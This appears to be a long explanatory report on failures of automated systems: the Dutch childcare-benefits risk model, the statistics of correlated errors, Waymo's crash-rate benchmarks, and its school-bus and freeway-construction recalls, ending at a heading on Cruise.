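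The number of checks also suggests that the model played a limited role. If employees checked the 100 highest-scoring applications every month from 2013 to 2019, they checked 8,400 in total. That is a fifth of the number of parents who had come forward by mid-2021, and some of the 8,400 applications must have been in order. The department's other description of the selection, with a threshold of 0.8, would allow for more checks.

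The model made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be checked. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents living legally in the country could be entitled to the benefit, but the indicator did not distinguish them from those who were not entitled. The regulator pointed out that the department could have predicted entitlement more accurately by combining nationality with residence status. In October 2018 the department dropped the indicator because retraining the model had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

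The regulator was sure of its finding for March 2016 to October 2018, because it had scorecards from that period. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented any training before March 2016. The regulator's section on the scale of the violations gives these dates for the model but no number of applicants, so nobody can work out from its findings how many families lost money because of the extra points. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

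Amnesty and the regulator disagree about whether the model discriminated by race. The regulator found too little evidence that it did. The department had not combined nationality with data such as country of birth, and the regulator found no sign that the department had intended or could have foreseen a distinction by ethnicity. Amnesty calls the model racial profiling because it regards nationality as part of ethnicity. It also cites officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". That remark is evidence about the officials who selected families by hand, but it is little evidence about the model, since people from the Dutch Caribbean normally have Dutch nationality and would have counted as Dutch.

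### Why shared errors matter

Officials treated thousands of families the same way because they applied the same rules to all of them. A simple calculation shows how much a correlated failure like this can widen the range of possible outcomes.

Suppose an agency makes n = 100,000 decisions a year and each has a probability p = 0.01 of being wrong. The expected number of errors is n × p = 1,000, whether or not the errors are connected. If they are independent, the variances of the individual decisions add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of the total:

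√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31

In nearly every year the agency will make between 900 and 1,100 errors.

Now suppose that all the decisions depend on one rule or one piece of software, which has a 1 percent chance each year of being wrong for everybody. The number of errors is then either 0 or 100,000. The average is still 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, but the standard deviation is:

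√(100,000² × 0.01 × 0.99) = 100,000 × √0.0099 ≈ 9,950

| | Independent errors | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 9,950 |
| Most likely result | About 1,000 errors | No errors |
| Worst year in a hundred, roughly | About 1,070 errors | 100,000 errors |

Real errors normally fall between these extremes. If every pair of decisions has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when all fail together, the variance is:

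n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 995, more than thirty times the figure for independent errors. A correlation that weak would be hard to notice in a few hundred files, but 100,000 decisions form so many pairs that their small effects add up.

In the Dutch case, unlike the extreme example, officials did not reclaim money from everyone who applied. But the decisions had a common cause, mainly the rule that a small mistake could cost a family the whole benefit. Shared software can also be a common cause, as in a fleet of driverless taxis that all run the same version.

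### Why a review of single decisions would miss it

An auditor who compared one of these files with the rules might have found nothing wrong. The signature was missing, and under the tax authority's reading of the law the parents had to repay. Checking more files against the rule would not have helped, because the rule itself was at fault. The employees who reviewed the model's selections worked under the same rule and could add to the harm.

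Rating the severity of a single decision would also have been misleading. On the five-level scale of Saeri and colleagues, a demand for €11,520 is a level 2 ("minor") financial loss. The 19,000 parents compensated by mid-2021 received at least €30,000 each, a total of at least €570 million, which is level 4 ("severe"). A manager who listed the risk as "family has to repay benefit after an administrative mistake" and scored it by one family's loss would have ranked it two levels too low.

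Multiplying the sum demanded by the number of families would underestimate the harm, because the demand can cause further losses. A household that has to repay €11,520 at once may borrow, fall behind on rent and lose its home, especially if it has no savings.

The early counts were also small. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. By mid-2021 about 180 times as many parents had come forward. An official who read the report could have asked how many other families the tax authority had treated under the same rules. That number would have been a better guide to the size of the problem than the 232 known cases.

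When the same rule or model applies to many people, the assessment needs to include how many people could be affected as well as the loss per person. EU law takes a related approach by listing the use of AI to assess entitlement to public benefits as high-risk, however much money is at stake in a single decision.

### How opacity delayed discovery

Parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. They could not tell whether they had made a mistake, whether the model had selected them or whether other families had the same problem. The employee handling the file could not have explained the score either.

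The data protection regulator received its first tip about the use of dual nationality in April 2017 and a similar one in July. That month the tax authority told the regulator that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The department's director said in April 2019 that this had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's report came out more than three years after the first tip. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his staff several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

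In 2013 an official requested monthly lists of how many applications came from each nationality. When the regulator later asked for the lists, the tax authority replied that an employee had deleted them because of privacy rules. The regulator could no longer establish how long the practice had lasted.

Amnesty International calls the model a "black box" and recommends that governments stop using such systems to detect benefit fraud. The model was a black box to the parents and employees, who saw only the outcome, but a scorecard is much easier to read than a neural network. It shows which indicators count and how many points each is worth, so the regulator could see the nationality indicator directly once it had the scorecards. The department could have used existing techniques to show employees the points behind each score. Most of the delay came from officials who withheld information or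 gave wrong answers, which can happen with any system. With a neural network, investigators would also have had to work out what the model was doing after they obtained it.

### Why the errors fell on particular groups

If officials had chosen applications at random, families with the same kind of mistake would have had the same chance of losing their benefit. Choosing them with a risk model made those chances unequal. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 100 families in each have forgotten a signature. If officials check 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, they will find about 2 missing signatures in the first and 10 in the second. The second group then has five times as many families facing ruin, even though both groups made the mistake equally often.

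Such a difference can also affect later versions of a model. If its developers treat every unchecked application as correct, the second group will appear to make five times as many mistakes, and the retrained model may select even more of its members. The tax authority kept no record of the model's training before March 2016, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened then.

The organised-fraud investigations concentrated the harm further. In one case, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials requested data on all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the officials' own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse and suggested a shared location as a likelier explanation. Nextens reported that half the parents at a day-care centre in Almere lost their benefit, and almost all of those who did were of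 foreign descent.

A national average would have hidden most of this. About 583,000 households received the benefit, so even if every family at a centre with 60 families had lost it, the national share of households losing it would have risen by only about 0.01 percentage points. To find the pattern, the tax authority would have had to compare the rates of checks and repayment demands between nationalities, income groups and childcare centres. It collected data on nationality to look for fraud, and could have used the same data to see whom its decisions were harming. The government's use of data-driven fraud profiling remains in dispute. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

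## Robotaxi collisions and crash rates

In the United States, companies that run driverless taxis must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Alphabet's Waymo, one such company, also publishes how many miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so researchers can calculate how often its cars crash and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

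Crash totals are of little use on their own. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also put more cars on the road. Totals also combine minor and serious crashes. Of the 186 crashes reported there in 2026 by early October, more than 80 percent caused no apparent injuries, and 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

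By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault, sorts them by severity, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Worst outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
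|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |

Waymo's page shows confidence intervals only in charts, but they can be recalculated from its other figures. For example, the page reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94.82 percent, which implies 3 crashes instead of 58. The intervals for the crash rates use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses and which suits counts of rare, independent events. The intervals for the reductions treat the human crash rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles.

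Waymo's own researchers did this analysis and published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The company lets anyone download the crash list and the mileage. The estimates have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the types of crash that automated cars have, cites the first of these comparisons, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82 percent, based on nearly forty times as many miles.

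### Choosing the human benchmark

The intervals in the table account only for random variation. They would be just as narrow if the human crash rate were wrong, and critics have focused on that rate.

A robotaxi company has strong reasons to report every injury, while many human drivers don't report injury crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward to account for them. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those comparisons.

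Human crash rates can count either crashes or crashed vehicles per mile, and the choice affects how robotaxis compare. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate.

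Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so San Francisco strongly affects the result. The human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. The Bay Area accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but almost 500 of the 841 injury crashes the company estimates it avoided. Without the Bay Area, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 73 percent.

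The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently checked robotaxi crash rates. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions in reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the 736 crashes to the police. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Because this estimate rests on 64 crashes, chance alone means the reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 percent.

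This comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo. It includes every Waymo crash that should have been reported, but only the human-driver crashes that were reported, and about half of all crashes go unreported. For injury crashes, the comparison showed an 81 percent reduction, close to Waymo's own figure.

The results differed by city, however. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both may be right. But the city contributes so much to Waymo's total that its benchmark should be checked separately.

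Other critics object to comparing robotaxis with the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that Waymo beats human drivers but calls the human record an "unlivable standard". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on today's traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which is needed to calculate their crash rate.

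Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims that it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The second comparison accounts for safer cars but not for how well people drive. Still, attentive drivers would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo's rate. If they had half as many as average, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs.

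The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous, and it leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. The results also don't apply to other companies. NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Amazon's Zoox, for example. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This can show that an unusually small share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its total is high or low. Teoh and colleagues read every report, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

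### The rule of three

Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The true rate in those cities could still be above zero.

If serious crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−r × n). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

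e^(−r × n) = 0.05

r × n = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also explains why a check of 1,000 chatbot answers with no errors leaves room for an error rate of 0.3 percent. For the three cities it gives:

| City | Miles without a serious crash | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
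| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, where even the upper bound for Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 70 percent below the human rate. In Austin, the upper bound is only just below the human rate. Atlanta's record is compatible with a rate more than 50 percent above the human rate, even though Waymo's page shows the same 100 percent reduction for Atlanta as for Los Angeles.

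### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive this far without killing anyone:

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

At the time, this seemed to make proof impossible until the cars were already on the roads in large numbers. Waymo has now driven that far. It had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and Waymo (2026) gave its pace that month as more than 4 million miles a week, so it passed 275 million in early July. At that pace, it would have reached about 350 million by mid-November.

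But those miles included fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times lists three that involved a Waymo: a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, one in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, and one in Dallas in August 2026 that killed a pedestrian. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. If only deaths that Waymo caused count, it has none, but then the human rate should also leave out drivers who were hit by somebody else, which would lower it. If all three crashes count, as they would under Waymo's own practice of counting crashes regardless of fault, the 3 in the formula becomes 7.75 and the required distance rises to about 710 million miles.

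Even then the comparison would be rough. The figure of 1.09 covers the whole country, including rural highways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. It is also based on the number of people killed, not the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

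### From minor crashes to deaths

At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. With so few expected, neither zero nor three deaths would clearly show whether the fleet is as safe as human drivers or twice as safe. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, which is 7 percent of the total for Waymo's 183 injury crashes and 58 percent for its three serious ones.

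Individual crashes can therefore change the results. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured. In November, a vehicle travelling at speed struck a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Both crashes happened too late for the June figures. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so it may well have to include both. Its count of serious crashes would then rise from three to five, and Los Angeles would no longer have a count of zero, even though Waymo's software may have been unable to prevent either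 crash.

Waymo's serious crashes probably can't be estimated from its injury crashes using the ratio for human drivers, who have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would suggest about ten serious ones, but it had three. If ten were the true average, a count of three or fewer would occur only about once in a hundred times.

One reason for the difference is that Waymo's cars avoid speeding and drunk driving, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Another is that nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, were between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. At low speeds, such collisions often cause neck pain but rarely kill anyone. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

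The ratio happened to overestimate the risk here. In other conditions it could underestimate it, because software can fail in ways that human drivers rarely do, as when one of Cruise's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A car might avoid nearly all minor collisions in city traffic and still mishandle one unusual situation at high speed, and no one could predict that from its injury record.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot cover mistakes that only the software would make, because crashes between human drivers don't include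 them.

### The Santa Monica collision

When there are too few severe crashes to calculate a reliable rate, investigators can examine a single crash closely. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, which was approaching in the other lane at 17 mph, braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

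The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before it.

In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it appears, which is a more demanding standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash statistics. With this model, researchers can assess a single collision without waiting for hundreds. They only need to estimate when such a driver would have started to brake, and can then calculate the impact speed.

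With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance over which it brakes. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. The modelled driver slowed only to 14 mph, a fall of 17² − 14² = 93, and therefore braked over 37 percent of the Waymo's braking distance. If both braked at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road, the Waymo began braking about two metres earlier, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in just over a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its software reacted about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have, which is plausible for a computer with sensors on every side.

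The comparison leaves out the seconds before the girl appeared. Both the car and the modelled driver approach at 17 mph, though a careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed down. By the same arithmetic, if the Waymo had approached at 15 mph and started to brake at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her, because 15² is only 225. The modelled driver would have hit her at under 3 mph, or missed her, if they had approached at 10 mph, and would have hit her at 23 mph or more from the legal limit of 25 mph.

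The approach speed affects the result more than the reaction time does, and people disagree about what speed to expect from a human driver. An academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* noted that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. The Waymo did well compared with those people, but it is much less clear whether it did as well as a careful parent would have. Waymo also ran the model itself and chose to publish this result. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph approach speed but gives no impact speed.

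NHTSA is asking about the part that the model leaves out. It opened an investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts it. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined the cause when it released its preliminary account in March. NHTSA's investigation came up again in a Reuters report of 9 November, carried in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which mentioned no outcome. (That report was mainly about whether a recall had cured a different fault, in how the cars behave around school buses.)

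### Which old miles still count

Waymo's 271 million miles come from several versions of its software and from cars with different equipment. Combining these miles makes sense only if the versions are alike in the ways that matter for safety. Waymo argues that most of the miles are recent, that splitting them would leave too little data in each group, and that researchers commonly pool different manufacturers' products when they study features such as automatic emergency braking.

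Waymo has had enough ordinary injury crashes to look at shorter periods separately. At the end of March 2026, it had reported 220.6 million miles, and the figures it gave then imply 156 injury crashes and the same three serious ones. Over the next three months, its cars therefore had about 27 more injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, well below the human rate. They had no more serious crashes, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 0.06 per million miles, against a human rate of 0.21. This bound is a little optimistic, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report, and some recent reports may still be missing.

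At 4 million miles a week, a single version of Waymo's software would need almost sixteen months to cover the 275 million miles needed to assess its rate of fatal crashes, even if it had none. If Waymo replaces that version sooner, its own record will be too short for this assessment.

New places raise the same problem. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) was adding a new vehicle, the Ojai, to its fleet and opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, none of which are in the published crash statistics. Safe driving in Phoenix is some evidence about Tampa, since the cars meet many of the same situations, but Tampa also has heavy rain and different junctions. Freeways differ even more, and the record on city streets did not cover encounters with freeway construction zones. On 17 November, FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026) reported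 an order that took the cars off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters".

Engineers cannot settle these questions by inspecting Waymo's software, because it relies on neural networks. Retraining it to handle roadworks might also change how it reacts to a running child, so the company has to test each new version again, on roads and in simulation, and judge the results against its own criteria to decide whether the version is safe enough to release. Crash statistics come after the release, and Waymo describes them as a check on that decision.

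Outsiders know less about why robotaxis collide. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led its cars into collisions, and to show what the software had perceived and planned wherever video alone did not make its behaviour clear. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space under each question is blank, though the regulator may have received full answers in confidence. Even full answers would describe what one version of the software did on one street, and would not show what the next version will do there.

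## Software faults shared by a whole robotaxi fleet

Waymo released a new version of its driving software on 20 August 2025 and installed it widely across its fleet in mid-September. Some of the cars then started driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the bus's left side, is extended. Human drivers often break this law too, but unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in Waymo's shared software can cause the same mistake in any of its cars that meets a school bus.

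An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one case, from 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the car's path. The Waymo came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the stop arm. The agency had only this one report, but it considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

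By late November, Austin's school district had counted 19 incidents of Waymos passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's schools knew of six by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles*. In one Austin case, a Waymo drove past the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). None of these incidents injured anyone.

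### How the fault arose

Waymo first said that the car in the Atlanta case had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. On 10 December, the company gave a different cause for the fault in general in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a defect to the agency.

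Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

The first event that Waymo later linked to this fault also happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, while studying why its cars were passing more school buses. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem again, along with figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided to call the update a recall. By then Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations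 its cars had received for this behaviour. The company made all these decisions itself, and its cars kept driving in the meantime.

### A recall with no part to replace

When Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis over a software fault, it reported that 100 percent of them had the defect. In a recall for a physical part such as an airbag, mechanics replace the part, and engineers can cut open the old one to see what was wrong with it. The part number shows which other cars have the same part. The recall form has boxes for the part number, supplier and country, but Waymo wrote "N/A" for the part number and left the other two blank.

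Shared software makes repairs fast. Waymo owns all the cars, so it did not have to write to owners and rely on them to visit a garage. It had updated the whole fleet more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

Showing that the repair works is harder. Waymo wrote on the form that its cars should no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It did not identify a broken component, and there may not have been one. The feature for keeping out of the way of buses had caused no known trouble before August, and the fault appeared only when Waymo combined it with the new prediction method. Engineers could trace the fault to that combination, whereas nobody can trace a chatbot's invented court case to a similarly specific cause. But robotaxi companies generally use trained neural networks for prediction, so a correction may change many weights at once or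 add a rule that overrides the network's output. In either case, the main evidence that the repair works is how the cars behave afterwards.

Before release, a developer can gather some of this evidence by replaying recordings of the known incidents in simulation and checking that the new version remains stopped. It can then repeat the test with the bus, children and other cars in different positions. As with any new version, it also has to rerun its older tests. Waymo reported that its update passed validation, and it sent the update to a few cars at a time. These tests cover the situations that engineers have recorded or thought of.

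After release, the useful measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses that end in an illegal pass. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for every relevant test, the criteria Waymo had used to judge safety, and an explanation of the software's decisions. NHTSA later asked for the same kind of explanation for the Santa Monica collision.

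Routine follow-up after a recall is less suited to software. In a letter about a later Waymo recall, Alex Ansley, who runs NHTSA's recall management division, requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. In the school-bus recall, every vehicle had already received it before the recall began. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo favours more discussion about how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating.

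### A wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the event from video.

The bus had stopped on a four-lane street to pick up pupils. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people at a distance advise cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them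 with human drivers.

The recalled software had made cars drive off because it calculated that they were in the way. This car waited and requested help, then drove off after a person gave it the wrong answer. Fixing the first problem would not necessarily have prevented the second. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo how its software and its remote assistants decide that a car may drive past a stopped school bus, so the agency had identified this weak point almost six weeks earlier.

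The human check was also weaker than it could have been, because one wrong answer from an assistant was enough to send the car past the bus. If cars asked for help at one in ten stopped buses and assistants got one answer in 100 wrong, one stop in 1,000 would end in an illegal pass, even if the software made no mistakes itself. Waymo could reduce this risk by making the car wait whenever its cameras and the assistant disagree about the stop arm, though cars would then sometimes wait behind buses unnecessarily.

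### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the software update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing.

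This is bad news for Waymo, but less conclusive than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks and drove about 18 million miles, at two million miles a week. If the agency's count runs to November 2026, it includes about 36 weeks of school after the fix. Waymo's weekly mileage had doubled by June, so if it averaged three million miles over those weeks, its cars drove about 108 million miles, six times as many as with the faulty version.

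| Share of incidents after the fix | Change in incidents per mile |
|---|---|
| 60% | 75% lower |
| 86% | No change |
| 90% | 50% higher |

All three shares are majorities, so outsiders cannot tell from NHTSA's statement whether the update removed most of the illegal passes or none of them. Closer reporting after the investigation began could also have raised the later count. The agency has the numbers to work this out, but it also has to establish what caused the later incidents, because remote assistants may have caused some of them.

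Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported. Citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to record the car and report it, and schools were closed for part of that time. Even so, about six months of school term without a citation would be a real change from the autumn of 2025, when Waymo received 12 in under two months.

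### Cars in closed road works

A second fault led Waymo's cars into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six cases in Phoenix, five of them on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. These clusters of five and seven cars in a day are examples of correlated failure, in which a site that causes one car to fail can do the same to others that pass it.

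Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the road works or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the school buses, a sensible aim could override a more important one. Waymo stopped freeway trips again, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognising road works and made them slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also changed its operations, for example by identifying planned closures in advance.

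In November three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from the freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The DMV noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too, as Brian Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

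### The San Francisco power cut

Making a car stop more readily can create other dangers. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stood still at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026). This is an aggregated news report, so it is weak evidence for the exact figures.

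Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote assistants for confirmation, and that the power cut had caused a spike in these requests. On a normal day, the requests arrive at different times, so a small team can answer them quickly. If 20 assistants each handle one request a minute and 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last car waits 50 minutes. The assistants guard against mistakes by single cars, but the whole fleet depends on the same team, which one power cut can overload.

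### Cruise and the pedestrian

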